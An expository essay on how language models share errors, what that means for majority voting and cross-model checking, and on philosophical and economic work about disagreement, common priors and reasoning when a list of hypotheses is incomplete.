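Shared errors are easy to measure in language models, because thousands of questions with known answers are available. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

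A random-choice baseline underestimates how often people answering independently would pick the same wrong answer, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But someone counting votes has much the same problem whether the models' shared errors come from a misleading source or a trick in the question.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied Kish's formula to nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither, and Kohli counted the most common answer among 100 people as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When Kohli asked the models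 to reason step by step, their errors became more alike.

Ambiguity in some of those items can't be the main explanation, because the effective number was still only 2.67 on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on a different test with fixed answers. On the ambiguous items, though, the models may have shared a reasonable reading that most people didn't choose.

In Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, 15 models answered 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. None of Kohli's panels did meaningfully better than its best member either:

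| Questions | Models | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between sentences (MNLI) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Relations between sentences (SNLI) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting does not help is too strong. The majority beat 11 of the 15 models and scored almost ten points above their average of about 0.75. You need an answer key to know which model is best, and without one, a vote is safer than picking a model at random.

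They also infer that the models collectively "know" the answers, because for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right. But each question had four options, so if 15 people guessed at random, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

Asking one model many times helps even less. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave 15 small and medium-sized models questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. Across questions, the errors in two answers from the same model typically had a correlation of about 0.91, so thirty answers gave about as much information as 1.1 independent ones. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. Every model tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, and averaging can't remove an error that all the answers share.

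### When disagreement between models predicts error

Two models that agree may both be right or may have made the same mistake, but if they disagree on a question with only one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) therefore treats agreement as weak evidence of correctness and disagreement as strong evidence that something needs checking. Its testers had accepted a wrong translation and didn't notice the error until a second model, which they were trying out to save money, produced a different one. They still had to check which model was wrong, and on some tasks two different outputs can both be acceptable.

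In Kohli's main test, the panel's answer was wrong on 9% of the items where all nine models agreed and 37% of the items where any of them differed. Disagreement was a useful warning, but you would expect nine independent judges who all agreed to be wrong far less than 9% of the time.

In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) use a test that needs only one answer. They run the first model's answer through a second model and measure how improbable the words are under that second model. The test's score is how often it rates a wrong answer as more improbable than a right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On general-knowledge exam questions it scored 0.73, against 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. A model that is confidently wrong shows little uncertainty, but a second model may still assign its answer a low probability.

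This works only if the second model doesn't share the first one's mistake. On trivia questions, one pair of models with nearly equal accuracy scored 0.42, which is worse than chance, while the first model's own uncertainty scored 0.85. On the exam questions, a model of the same size from a different developer checked answers as well as a much stronger one. On trivia, stronger checkers did better, presumably because they knew facts the first model didn't. All the models were small, and no checker was less accurate than the model it checked, so these results don't show how much weight to give a weaker model's objection. Having the second model answer the question itself takes more compute but can work much better. On school arithmetic problems, comparing the two answers scored 0.90, while the test that uses less compute scored 0.62.

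Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study the errors that such comparisons miss. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and those errors have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both accept a false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and a second accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both will accept 0.5% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, that rises to about 3.1%, and the first model accepts about 62% of the false claims that the second accepts, instead of 10%.

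In their tests of 15 models, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Pairing models from different developers helped less than people often assume. When the researchers read the models' judgements from their internal activity, the average correlation between errors was 0.26 for these pairs and 0.36 for pairs from the same developer. But the two models still both accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-developer pairs. These rates also depended on the models' individual error rates, which varied widely.

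Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. You can ask two models, in separate questions, whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. If both models say yes to both questions, they have certainly both made a mistake. If both say only that 61 is larger, they are also wrong, but this check won't catch them because their answers are consistent.

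## What happens when the parties keep exchanging opinions

People who disagree usually keep talking after they first exchange opinions, and each can learn more from the other's replies. Economists and computer scientists have concluded that if both people are honest and reason well, they should end up with the same opinion. This is so unlike ordinary experience that much of the later research is about which of these assumptions people fail to meet.

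### Aumann's theorem

This research began when Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people must have the same credence in a claim if three conditions hold:

- They have a common prior, a probability distribution that both shared before receiving their separate information.
- Each has updated on their own information by Bayes' rule.
- Their present credences are common knowledge. Both know them, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

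Neither has to know what the other's evidence is.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose it is common knowledge that Ruth's credence in a claim is r and Clara's is c. Let S be the set of possibilities that their common knowledge leaves open. Ruth's private information narrows S to one part, and the parts she might have ended up with together make up S. Her credence must be r in every part, because otherwise it would not be common knowledge. Someone who had the common prior and knew only that the truth was in S would have a credence that is an average of Ruth's credences across the parts, which is r. By the same reasoning about Clara's information, that person's credence would also be c. Nobody can have two credences in one claim, so r and c are equal.

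Real people never have perfect common knowledge, but *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) proves that approximate common knowledge still limits how far apart two people's credences can be.

Two people often need to announce their opinions more than once to create common knowledge. Aumann imagines two people who regard every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. Each tosses it once in private. One gets heads and the other tails, so their credences that the next toss will land heads are 2/3 and 1/3. If they know that each made a single toss, they can work out each other's results and both move to 1/2. But three heads in four tosses would also give 2/3, and one head in four would give 1/3. If neither knows how many tosses the other made, they may still disagree after hearing each other's credences, and will have to announce new ones.

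### Talking until they agree

*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) showed that two people with a common prior who keep announcing their credences and updating will eventually agree, as long as there are only finitely many things each might have learned. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) illustrates this with nine equally likely possibilities. We can picture these as nine boxes, one of which contains a photograph that Ruth and Clara have lost.

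Boxes 1–3 are on the top shelf, 4–6 on the middle shelf and 7–9 on the bottom shelf. Boxes 1–4 are red, 5–8 are blue and 9 is green. Ruth remembers only which shelf the photograph is on, and Clara remembers only the colour of the box. Both know how the boxes are arranged and what the other can remember. A leak has soaked boxes 3 and 4, and the sisters want to know how likely it is that the photograph is ruined. The photograph is in box 1.

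1. Ruth remembers the top shelf, so she says 1/3. Clara remembers a red box, so she says 1/2. Neither learns anything. Ruth knew that the box was red, because every box on the top shelf is. Clara knew that it was on the top or middle shelf, and Ruth would have said 1/3 in either case.
2. Ruth says 1/3 again. If the photograph were in box 4, she would have remembered the middle shelf, and Clara's 1/2 would have told her that the box was red. Box 4 is the only red box on that shelf, so Ruth would have become certain that the photograph was ruined. She hasn't, so Clara can rule out box 4.
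3. That leaves Clara with boxes 1–3, and she says 1/3.

Each sister could have predicted the other's first figure, so they knew each other's credences from the start and still disagreed. But the credences weren't yet common knowledge. As far as Clara knew, the photograph might have been in box 4, in which case Ruth couldn't have known whether Clara would say 1/2 or 0. Clara knew what would have made Ruth change her figure, so she learned something when Ruth didn't change it.

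Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also construct examples in which two people repeat the same conflicting credences as many times as you like, then suddenly agree.

### Agreement that wastes information

In the box example, the sisters end up where they would have been if they had simply told each other the shelf and the colour. Exchanging opinions doesn't always achieve this. Suppose each sister tosses a fair coin, sees only her own result, and estimates the probability that the two coins match. Ruth can't infer anything about Clara's coin from her own, so she says 1/2, and Clara says the same. They agree immediately and will learn nothing by repeating their credences. But if either said how her coin landed, the other would know whether the coins match.

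Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that such cases are rare in a mathematical sense, because a slight change to the probabilities usually removes the problem. Suppose both sisters know that Clara's coin lands heads 51% of the time. Ruth will now say 0.51 if she saw heads and 0.49 if she saw tails, so Clara can tell what she saw. But if Ruth says "about half" instead of giving an exact figure, Clara again learns nothing. People seldom state their credences to two decimal places, so they probably fail to pool their information much more often than the theorem suggests. They can avoid the problem by describing their evidence as well as their conclusions.

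### How long agreement takes

Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, expected to find that honest people disagree because reaching agreement would take absurdly long. He proved nearly the opposite. Suppose two people with a common prior want a probability of at least 1 − δ that their credences will differ by no more than ε. By announcing their credences in turn, they can achieve this in at most

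1/(δε²) messages

To have a 90% chance of being within 0.1 of each other, the parties need at most 1/(0.1 × 0.1²), or 1,000, messages. For a 99% chance of being within 0.01, the limit is a million. This limit doesn't depend on how much either person knows.

In his proof, Aaronson squares each person's credence and averages it over all possible states of the world, weighted by the common prior. This average can't exceed 1. As long as the probability that the two differ by more than ε is above δ, each message leaves the listener with an average more than δε² higher than the speaker's. The listener speaks next, so the average keeps rising, which can happen at most 1/(δε²) times. Each message can be as short as "high", "low" or "medium" compared with what an onlooker would expect, though the limit he proves for this version is about 3,000 times larger.

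The probability of agreement is what the two people would calculate from their common prior before they start. If that prior is badly wrong, they may actually take much longer to agree. They also have to calculate like perfect Bayesians. Aaronson gives a method for people with limited computing power to imitate such a conversation, but it is much too slow to use.

### Agreement between imperfect reasoners

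*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the common prior and full Bayesian updating with a condition that people can check against past cases. Its example is a doctor working with a predictive model. The model has learned from far more patients, but the doctor notices things that are hard to enter into a computer, such as how a patient reacts to touch. For each patient, the two take turns announcing a probability and later learn the correct answer.

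The condition, conversation calibration, concerns only the two most recent figures. Among all patients for whom, at a given point in the conversation, the doctor said 30% and the model then predicted 60%, about 60% should turn out to have the disease. The doctor's replies to the model must pass the same test. If the doctor said 30% and the model predicted 60% for every patient, however long the exchange continued, calibration would require both 30% and 60% of the same patients to have the disease, so at least one of the two must be badly calibrated. This argument is much like Aumann's proof, but it uses a count of patients instead of a common prior.

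If both are calibrated in this way over enough patients, their figures come within ε of each other in at most 1/(δε²) rounds for all but a fraction δ of the patients. This is the same limit as Aaronson's, under much weaker assumptions. Their final figures for those patients are also more accurate overall than the ones either began with. If they only name the treatment they think best, the limit falls to 1/(δε), where ε now measures how much worse each considers the other's choice than their own. With δ and ε both at 0.1, the limit is 100 rounds instead of 1,000.

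Collina and colleagues give an efficient way to make any model meet the condition, but the doctor has to meet it too. The guarantee doesn't cover people or language models that discuss a question without being calibrated in this way.

Calibrated parties can still agree without pooling what they know. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) identifies a condition that prevents this. If the parties' combined information can improve on always predicting the same figure, at least one party's own information must improve on it slightly too. The two coins don't meet this condition, because together they settle the question but each is useless alone. The paper also proves that when Bayesians with a common prior agree, their prediction is at least as accurate as the best rule that adds up a weighted contribution from each piece of information, though it can miss information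 that is useful only in combination.

In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) construct problems in which two parties immediately agree on which action is best, but could do far better by exchanging C bits of information (one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). The action they agree on earns a reward of only 2^(−C/2) on a scale with a maximum of 1, or about 0.03 if C is 10. The parties may also stop agreeing if they continue talking. Once their agreement is permanent, the reward is at least 2^(−C/2), but reaching that point can take longer than telling each other everything they have seen.

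Bedaywi and colleagues propose using an algorithm to sort each party's possible observations into a small number of groups that preserve nearly all the information needed for a good decision. Each party then reports which group its observation falls into, instead of its opinion. This can take many more than C bits, so it suits problems that a short conversation could solve. The parties must also want the same outcome and know how their observations are related.

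### What persistent disagreement reveals

If two people go on disagreeing, at least one of Aumann's conditions has failed. One way to look for the failure is to check whether they can predict each other's replies. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that useful quantum computers will exist by 2050, and Alice tells him she thinks it is 90%. Most people in her position would expect him to move to perhaps 10% or 15%. Aaronson points out that if they have a common prior and reason well, she should expect his next figure to be 90% on average. He will combine everything he can infer from her figure with what he already knows, and she can't foresee whether that will put him above or below 90%.

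Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, observe that people in ordinary arguments can easily predict that the other person won't change sides, and conclude that somebody isn't using the information in what the other says. But the rule requires only that the average answer you expect from the other person match your own credence. Before Ruth gave her second answer about the photograph, Clara could tell that Ruth had a 3/4 chance of repeating 1/3 and a 1/4 chance of jumping to 1. The average is 1/2, which was Clara's own credence, yet Clara would have been right to bet that Ruth's answer would be lower than hers. To show that someone is failing to update, you need many conversations in which the occasional large jumps never come.

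Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove in *Rational Dialogues* (2023) that almost any finite exchange of credences could be the start of a perfectly rational conversation. Two rational people might both say 1/4 several times and then both say 3/4. The only rule is that if one of them claims to be certain, the other must agree at once. A transcript therefore can't prove that anyone was irrational unless it breaks this rule. It can still make irrationality likely, because the proof uses a pattern of private information tailored to each conversation, and many of those patterns would be unlikely in real life.

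Insincerity and distrust can also keep people disagreeing, but Cowen and Hanson note that small doubts can explain only small differences. If two people are each 98% sure that the other is honest and has understood them, and both know this, the remaining doubt can't explain why one gives a claim a probability of 0.2 and the other 0.8.

People who start with different priors can still disagree after sharing all their evidence. Suppose Ruth starts with a credence of 0.8 that the piano was in the living room, while Clara starts at 0.2. They then share all their evidence, which favours the living room by a likelihood ratio of 4. Ruth moves to about 0.94 and Clara to 0.5. The evidence has multiplied both their odds by 4, so Ruth's odds are still 16 times Clara's. If they differ only in their priors, each should be able to say what the other would conclude from any piece of evidence. If two people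 can't understand how the other reached their conclusion, the cause is more likely to be evidence they haven't shared, or a possibility that only one of them has thought of.

Sometimes discussion predictably drives people further apart. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst points out that standard Bayesian assumptions make this irrational, regardless of people's background beliefs or whom they trust. He rejects those assumptions and argues that predictable polarisation can be rational.

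### Whether it is somebody's fault

Cowen and Hanson think most disagreement lasts because chance affects people's opinions, for example through their mood or how they first heard about a subject, and most people don't correct for this. They assume, without much evidence, that they reason better than others. In one survey, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. In another, almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the ten leading figures in their field.

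People readily criticise this habit in others, such as the judge who won't step aside from a case in which he has an interest, or the school administrator who favours her own son for an award. Cowen and Hanson therefore call typical disagreements dishonest, by which they mean that people break a standard of rationality they apply to everyone else, not that people are lying.

Cowen and Hanson also try to estimate how few people meet that standard. If one person in 10,000 did, and two billion people each had 100 long conversations, about 1,000 pairs of such people should have met and stopped having disagreements of this kind. They know of no such pairs, but this is weak evidence, since 1,000 pairs among two billion people could easily go unnoticed. The surveys are better evidence for their case. They show that many people overrate themselves, though not how much of any particular dispute this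 explains.

The charge of irrationality depends on whether reasonable people can have different priors. Aumann cites the economist John Harsanyi's view that people who had always received the same information would have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann adds that his own theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other often disagree "heartily". But he doesn't consider such disagreement conclusive, because each person may think the other has a systematic bias.

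Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon priors require origin disputes*, defends common priors by asking where priors come from. Suppose Ruth inherited genes that made her trusting and Clara inherited genes that made her suspicious, so they start with different credences that a politician is honest. Each could as easily have inherited the other's genes, and the genes have nothing to do with the politician. If Ruth accepts this, she has no reason to think that her starting point is more accurate than Clara's. Hanson proves that Bayesians must have the same priors if they agree enough about the origins of their priors and their priors fit their beliefs about those origins.

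This is close to the independence principle, since it forbids Ruth to favour her starting point merely because it is hers. It also requires her to treat the way she acquired her prior as evidence, which is questionable. If cruel or deluded people had raised you, you might have had terrible beliefs. It seems more natural to call those beliefs mistaken than to call them a correct response to different evidence. Hanson can reply that you then have a reason to prefer your actual prior, because a better process produced it. But you need evidence that the process was better, and the person you disagree with may think a better process produced their prior.

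Aaronson rejects the common prior even as an idealisation. He argues that five-year-olds who go to Sunday school are acquiring a prior, not updating one over all possible religions. He also asks what could determine the single correct prior. Shared human genes can't, because a prior that covers everything must also cover the chance of having been some other kind of creature. Mathematics doesn't obviously supply one either. One proposal gives more probability to whatever a shorter computer program can produce, but the length of a program depends on the programming language.

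Even if Alice can calculate what she would think with Bob's prior, Aaronson says, she has not thereby been given a reason to adopt it. He doesn't conclude that every prior is rational, which would justify almost any belief. He suggests instead that having a certain prior can be part of being a certain person, as when Shakespeare's Julius Caesar refuses to believe that he is in particular danger. (Since Caesar is then murdered, the example also illustrates what is wrong with choosing beliefs in this way.)

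Aaronson makes a good case that nobody has identified a prior that everyone must share. But Cowen and Hanson's criticism doesn't require a single correct prior, so it still applies to people who trust their own opinions only because they overrate themselves. Someone whose prior differs for other reasons may have made no mistake.

People without a common prior could try to construct one, but this may take a long time. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) gives a procedure in which the number of messages can grow in proportion to the number of possible states of the world, whereas Aaronson's limit doesn't depend on that number. In a single dispute, Ruth and Clara can instead keep their own priors and tell each other how strongly each piece of evidence favours one room over the other. They may still disagree at the end, but each will have used what the other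 knows.

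## When the true answer is missing from your list

Ruth and Clara can share all their evidence, agree on how strongly it favours the living room over the den, and still both be wrong, because the piano stood in the hall. Exchanging evidence helps people choose between possibilities they have already thought of. Neither sister will give the hall any credence until she thinks of it, and if only one of them does, they no longer have a common prior.

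### The cost of assuming that a list is complete

A doctor treating a patient with upper abdominal pain considers gallstones, a stomach ulcer and pancreatitis, and keeps a credence of 0.05 for "none of these". Philosophers call this last option a catch-all hypothesis. A colleague reviews the case and rejects her whole list without suggesting an alternative. She knows from past cases that he rejects a list 95% of the time when the right diagnosis is missing from it, and 5% of the time when the right diagnosis is on it. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.05, or 19. Multiplying the catch-all's prior odds of 1 to 19 by this ratio gives even odds, so her credence in it rises from 0.05 to 0.5.

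If she had started at zero, she would have stayed there, because zero multiplied by 19 is still zero. Even if a hundred more colleagues rejected the list, she would have to conclude that every one of them was mistaken.

She would probably think less of them too. Suppose she is 90% confident that her colleague's record is as good as I have described, and gives the other 10% to his being a contrarian who rejects half of all lists, complete or not. If she is certain that her list is complete, one rejection lowers her confidence in him from 90% to 47%, and a second, about another patient, lowers it to 8%. If she had put 0.05 on the catch-all, the first rejection would have lowered it only to 63%, because she could also explain the rejection by his being right.

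A betting argument also counts against such certainty. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, traces it to a 1955 paper by Abner Shimony. Suppose the doctor's credences are 0.6 for gallstones, 0.3 for an ulcer and 0.1 for pancreatitis, which leaves nothing for any other diagnosis. She should then be willing to pay £60, £30 and £10 for bets that each pay £100 if the corresponding diagnosis is right. The bets cost £100 in total, so she breaks even if one of the diagnoses is right, loses £100 if none is, and can't make a profit.

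### Making room for a new hypothesis

The colleague now says he is thinking of a heart attack, which can cause pain in the upper abdomen. Coming to consider a possibility you hadn't considered before is called awareness growth. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson use the term both for ideas that are new to everyone, as the greenhouse effect once was, and for familiar ideas that slipped someone's mind. The doctor knew about heart attacks but wasn't considering them, so she would have made the same decision if she had never heard of them.

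Bayes' rule can't tell her what to do next, because it revises credences that she already has, and she had none specifically for a heart attack. In 2013 the economists Karni and Vierø proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism, which keeps the ratios between the old hypotheses. If the doctor had thought her list complete and now gives a heart attack 0.2, the other three diagnoses share the remaining 0.8 in their old proportions:

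| Diagnosis | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gallstones | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Stomach ulcer | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Pancreatitis | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Heart attack | – | 0.20 |

Gallstones are still twice as likely as an ulcer. If a test then rules out a heart attack, ordinary Bayesian updating returns her probabilities to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which explains the rule's name. The rule doesn't determine how much probability a new explanation should get, so she needs some other basis for the 0.2.

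If a doctor's catch-all had already risen to 0.5, her three original diagnoses would be at 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. When she added a heart attack to her list, she could take its probability from the catch-all, perhaps giving it 0.4 and keeping 0.1 for anything else. She wouldn't have to lower her credence in any of the original diagnoses, and the ratios between them would again stay the same.

### When a new possibility changes the old ratios

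It is easy to find cases in which you shouldn't keep the ratios, though keeping them seems sensible for the doctor. In one of Steele and Stefánsson's examples, your partner tells you she is working late, but that evening you see her go into your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair and aren't just warm friends. Then someone suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. You should now think an affair less likely relative to friendship, because friends planning a party also have a reason to lie to you. Suppose you had thought the lie 20 times as probable if they were having an affair as if they were just friends. If the possibility of a party makes the lie five times as probable between friends as you had thought, that ratio falls to 4.

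The ratios can change even if you only divide your old possibilities more finely. Steele and Stefánsson imagine that you are going to a foreign film, which could be a thriller or a comedy. Then you realize that the language might be simple or difficult. You know the cinema's owner prefers films with simple language, and you associate simple language with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely than before.

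Defenders of reverse Bayesianism can describe such cases as two steps, in which you first become aware of the party and keep your ratios, then learn something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing in the second step could count as learning. The defence also makes the rule much less useful, since you want to know what your ratios should be once you have thought about the party.

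Pettigrew retells a case from Anna Mahtani. You are staying with Bob, who is a tenant, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You give a credence of one half to Bob and one half to his landlord, so you also give one half to "a tenant is singing". Then you realise there may be another tenant. If you keep both the ratio of "landlord" to "Bob" and the ratio of "landlord" to "a tenant", then "Bob" and "a tenant" must still have equal credences, which leaves no credence for the other tenant.

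Pettigrew's own example is less convincing. You know nothing about Jan's politics, so you assign a probability of one third each to liberal, centrist and conservative. If you then learn that there are two kinds of liberal, you might give each of the four positions one quarter, which raises the probability that Jan is liberal to one half. Pettigrew says only that this is permissible. But the number of names for a position is poor evidence of how many people hold it, and this method would let you raise the probability of any position by subdividing it.

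People often learn of a new possibility and evidence about it at the same time. *Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont 2021) describes a patient who gives credences of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 to diseases A, B and C. His doctor tells him that C has two variants and that his tests rule out the second. Piermont's rule is to extend the old credences to the new possibilities, then update on the evidence. If the patient splits his credence in C equally between its variants, he ends at 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The ratio of A to B stays the same because the news ruled out no part of either. If the news rules out part of every possibility he had considered, the rule allows almost any change. Physicists who first heard of relativity were in roughly this position.

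*Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) gives the most important example for someone facing a disagreement. You are fairly sure you understand a situation, and you see another person acting in ways that make no sense to you, so you conclude that they are irrational. Then you learn of a fact you had never considered. Even if it doesn't explain their behaviour, it shows that you understood the situation less well than you thought, so they are more likely to have had a good reason. The doctor who dismissed her colleague as a contrarian should reconsider that judgment as soon as she finds that her list was incomplete.

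She should be more careful if the person who raises the possibility stands to gain from it. A defence barrister may name another suspect to make jurors doubt the client's guilt. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) notes that using reverse Bayesianism between people with competing interests may be open to objection, since one of them may have chosen which possibilities to reveal.

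### Whether a catch-all can have a probability

The doctor's 0.05 for "something else" is controversial. In 1990 the philosopher Wesley Salmon complained of the "utter intractability" of this catch-all hypothesis. To update on a blood test, you need to know how probable the result is under each hypothesis. Gallstones make some results likely and others unlikely, but "something else" could be any other condition, so it's unclear how probable a given result would be under it.

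Steele and Stefánsson have two further doubts about the catch-all. First, taken literally, it covers every possibility you haven't thought of, and it is hard to see how you could grasp that without already having some idea of the full range. Second, many people never suspect their list is incomplete, so a model of how they reason shouldn't include a catch-all. For people who do suspect it, Steele and Stefánsson accept what they call a subjective catch-all, which stands for possibilities you think you may have left out and might later be able to describe.

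De Canson (2024) defends the fuller version in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*. On the orthodox Bayesian view, if you have a credence in a claim, you must also have one in its negation. The doctor has a credence in "gallstones, an ulcer or pancreatitis". Since that claim isn't a necessary truth, she must also have a credence in "none of these", whether or not she expects to think of anything new.

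In reply to Salmon, de Canson points out that you can know a good deal about a hypothesis without being able to spell it out. Suppose a friend gives you a wrapped book, and the only kinds you can think of are novels and poetry. If your friend loves experimental literature, you have good reason to think the book is neither. A hypothesis can also be hard to assess even if it has a name. If a physicist tells you there are two leading theories of fundamental physics, and you understand neither, you may have no better idea how likely each is to be true than how likely both are to be wrong.

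De Canson therefore treats all awareness growth as learning to make finer distinctions. When you first hear of short stories, you split "something else" into short stories and whatever remains, much as the doctor separated heart attacks from the rest of her catch-all.

The book example shows that some catch-alls have a sensible probability, but not that all do. It also leaves the two sides closer than they first appear, since both would let the doctor reserve 0.05 because she suspects a gap. They disagree about someone who has never wondered whether the list is complete. De Canson would say this person still needs a credence in the catch-all, while Steele and Stefánsson see no reason to attribute one to them.

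Salmon's problem is also less serious when the evidence is a colleague's dissent. The doctor can't say how probable a blood result is if the cause isn't on her list, but she knows how often her colleague rejects an incomplete list, whichever cause is missing.

### What the standard arguments support

Philosophers have several arguments for updating on evidence by Bayes' rule. Pettigrew takes six of them and asks what they imply when you become aware of a new possibility instead. They all support the same rule for evidence, but for awareness growth they support three different ones:

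- Some tell you to adopt whichever plan for updating has the best expected results by your present credences. You can't calculate this for discoveries that you haven't imagined, so these arguments allow any response at all.
- Others concern guaranteed losses, of money or of accuracy. They require your present credence to be a weighted average of the credences you might move to. This rules out very little, because a strange response to one discovery can balance an equally strange response to another.
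- The rest tell you to choose the new credences that your old ones rate most highly. If you have only divided an old possibility more finely, you must then keep all your old credences exactly as they were. If the new possibility lies outside your old list, these arguments also allow anything.

Pettigrew thinks the last group is too demanding even when it gives an answer, because it assumes that your old credences should still guide you. You may have chosen them with a particular list in mind, and finding out that the list was incomplete can be a good reason to start again. New evidence gives you such a reason less often, since you have usually considered in advance that you might get it. The disruption is normally limited, so learning that Jan could be a leftist may change your opinions about Jan's politics, but not about what you had for breakfast.

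Reverse Bayesianism is therefore better as a starting point than as a rule. To see whether it fits a case, you can ask what you would believe now if you had known about the new possibility from the start. The doctor would probably still think gallstones twice as likely as an ulcer. But if you had thought of the surprise party before you saw your partner at the door, you would never have been so sure of an affair.

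### Belot's charge of arrogance

Bayesians can seem too sure of themselves even when their list is complete. Suppose you watch an endless sequence of 0s and 1s to learn whether some hypothesis about the whole sequence is true. Under the usual assumptions, you must be certain that your credence will approach 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, objects that this makes "a certain sort of arrogance rationally mandatory" ("orgulity" is an old word for pride).

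His argument concerns people who remain open-minded. Whatever digits they have seen so far, some further run would raise their credence above one half and another would lower it below. One can then construct a sequence that moves their credence up and down forever, so that it never settles. In a sense of "almost all" taken from topology, almost all sequences do this, yet a Bayesian must give them a total probability of zero.

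That sense of "almost all" is a questionable guide to what to expect. By the same standard, almost all infinite sequences of coin tosses have no long-run frequency of heads, yet few people would therefore doubt that a fair coin's frequency of heads will settle near one half. *Pride and Probability* also finds natural kinds of problem in which success is typical even in the topological sense, and more complex ones in which failure is typical.

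In *Bayesian humility*, Elga (2015) replies that Belot's charge applies only to Bayesians who accept countable additivity. Countable additivity requires that, for an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the probability that one of them is true equals the sum of their individual probabilities. Some Bayesians reject this and require it only for finite lists.

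For example, suppose a machine prints one digit a day. You are 50% confident that it will print 0 forever, and 50% confident that it will print a 1 on exactly one day. If you accept countable additivity, the probabilities you assign to the 1 appearing on each particular day must add up to 50%, so nearly all of that 50% falls within some finite period. Once that period has passed with nothing but 0s, you will be almost sure that no 1 is coming.

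Suppose instead that you think the 1 is equally likely to appear on any day. Each day must then have a probability of zero, since any larger probability, added up over infinitely many days, would exceed 100%. A million 0s will not change your mind, because you gave zero probability to the 1 appearing in the first million days. If the machine prints 0 forever, you will never move from 50%. You know this in advance, so you are only 50% confident that you will reach the truth.

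Elga concludes that Bayesians who reject countable additivity can be as humble as they like. But a million observations taught you nothing in the example, which suggests a possible drawback. In *Deceptive Credences*, Gong and colleagues raise the worse problem that modest credences of the kind Elga proposes can lead someone to become certain of something false. Researchers are still studying the mathematical connection between countable additivity and convergence to the truth. *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* (2026) shows that one strong form of convergence isn't equivalent to a limited form of countable additivity.

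None of this would help a doctor who has left heart attacks off her list. Her certainty that more tests will lead her to the truth rests on her own credences, which give no probability to the right diagnosis. The tests may make her more confident of whichever wrong diagnosis fits best. Rejecting countable additivity wouldn't add a heart attack to her list, but keeping 0.05 for the catch-all would at least give her a reason to look for one.

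### Expecting surprises you can't describe

People can know that they are missing something without knowing what it is. Halpern and Piermont represent this with "shadow propositions", blank placeholders for facts you can't yet state. When somebody tells you a new fact, you decide which placeholder it fills, and you may also change your mind about how many are left.

In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) ask how such a person should act. They start with people who don't suspect that anything is missing. In a well-known story about colonial India, the governor offers a bounty for dead cobras, and local people begin to breed them. The number of cobras goes up, and the governor has to revise his picture of the situation because it can't explain the increase. By contrast, the members of an imaginary tribe pray before dawn every day because they believe that the sun won't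 rise otherwise. They never skip a day and the sun always rises, so they never see anything that conflicts with their belief.

To allow for people who expect surprises, Halpern and colleagues add two quantities. One is the chance, s, that an action will lead to something you can't explain. The other is your best guess, v, at how much such a discovery would be worth to you. Then

value of an action = s × v + (1 − s) × its expected value if there is no surprise

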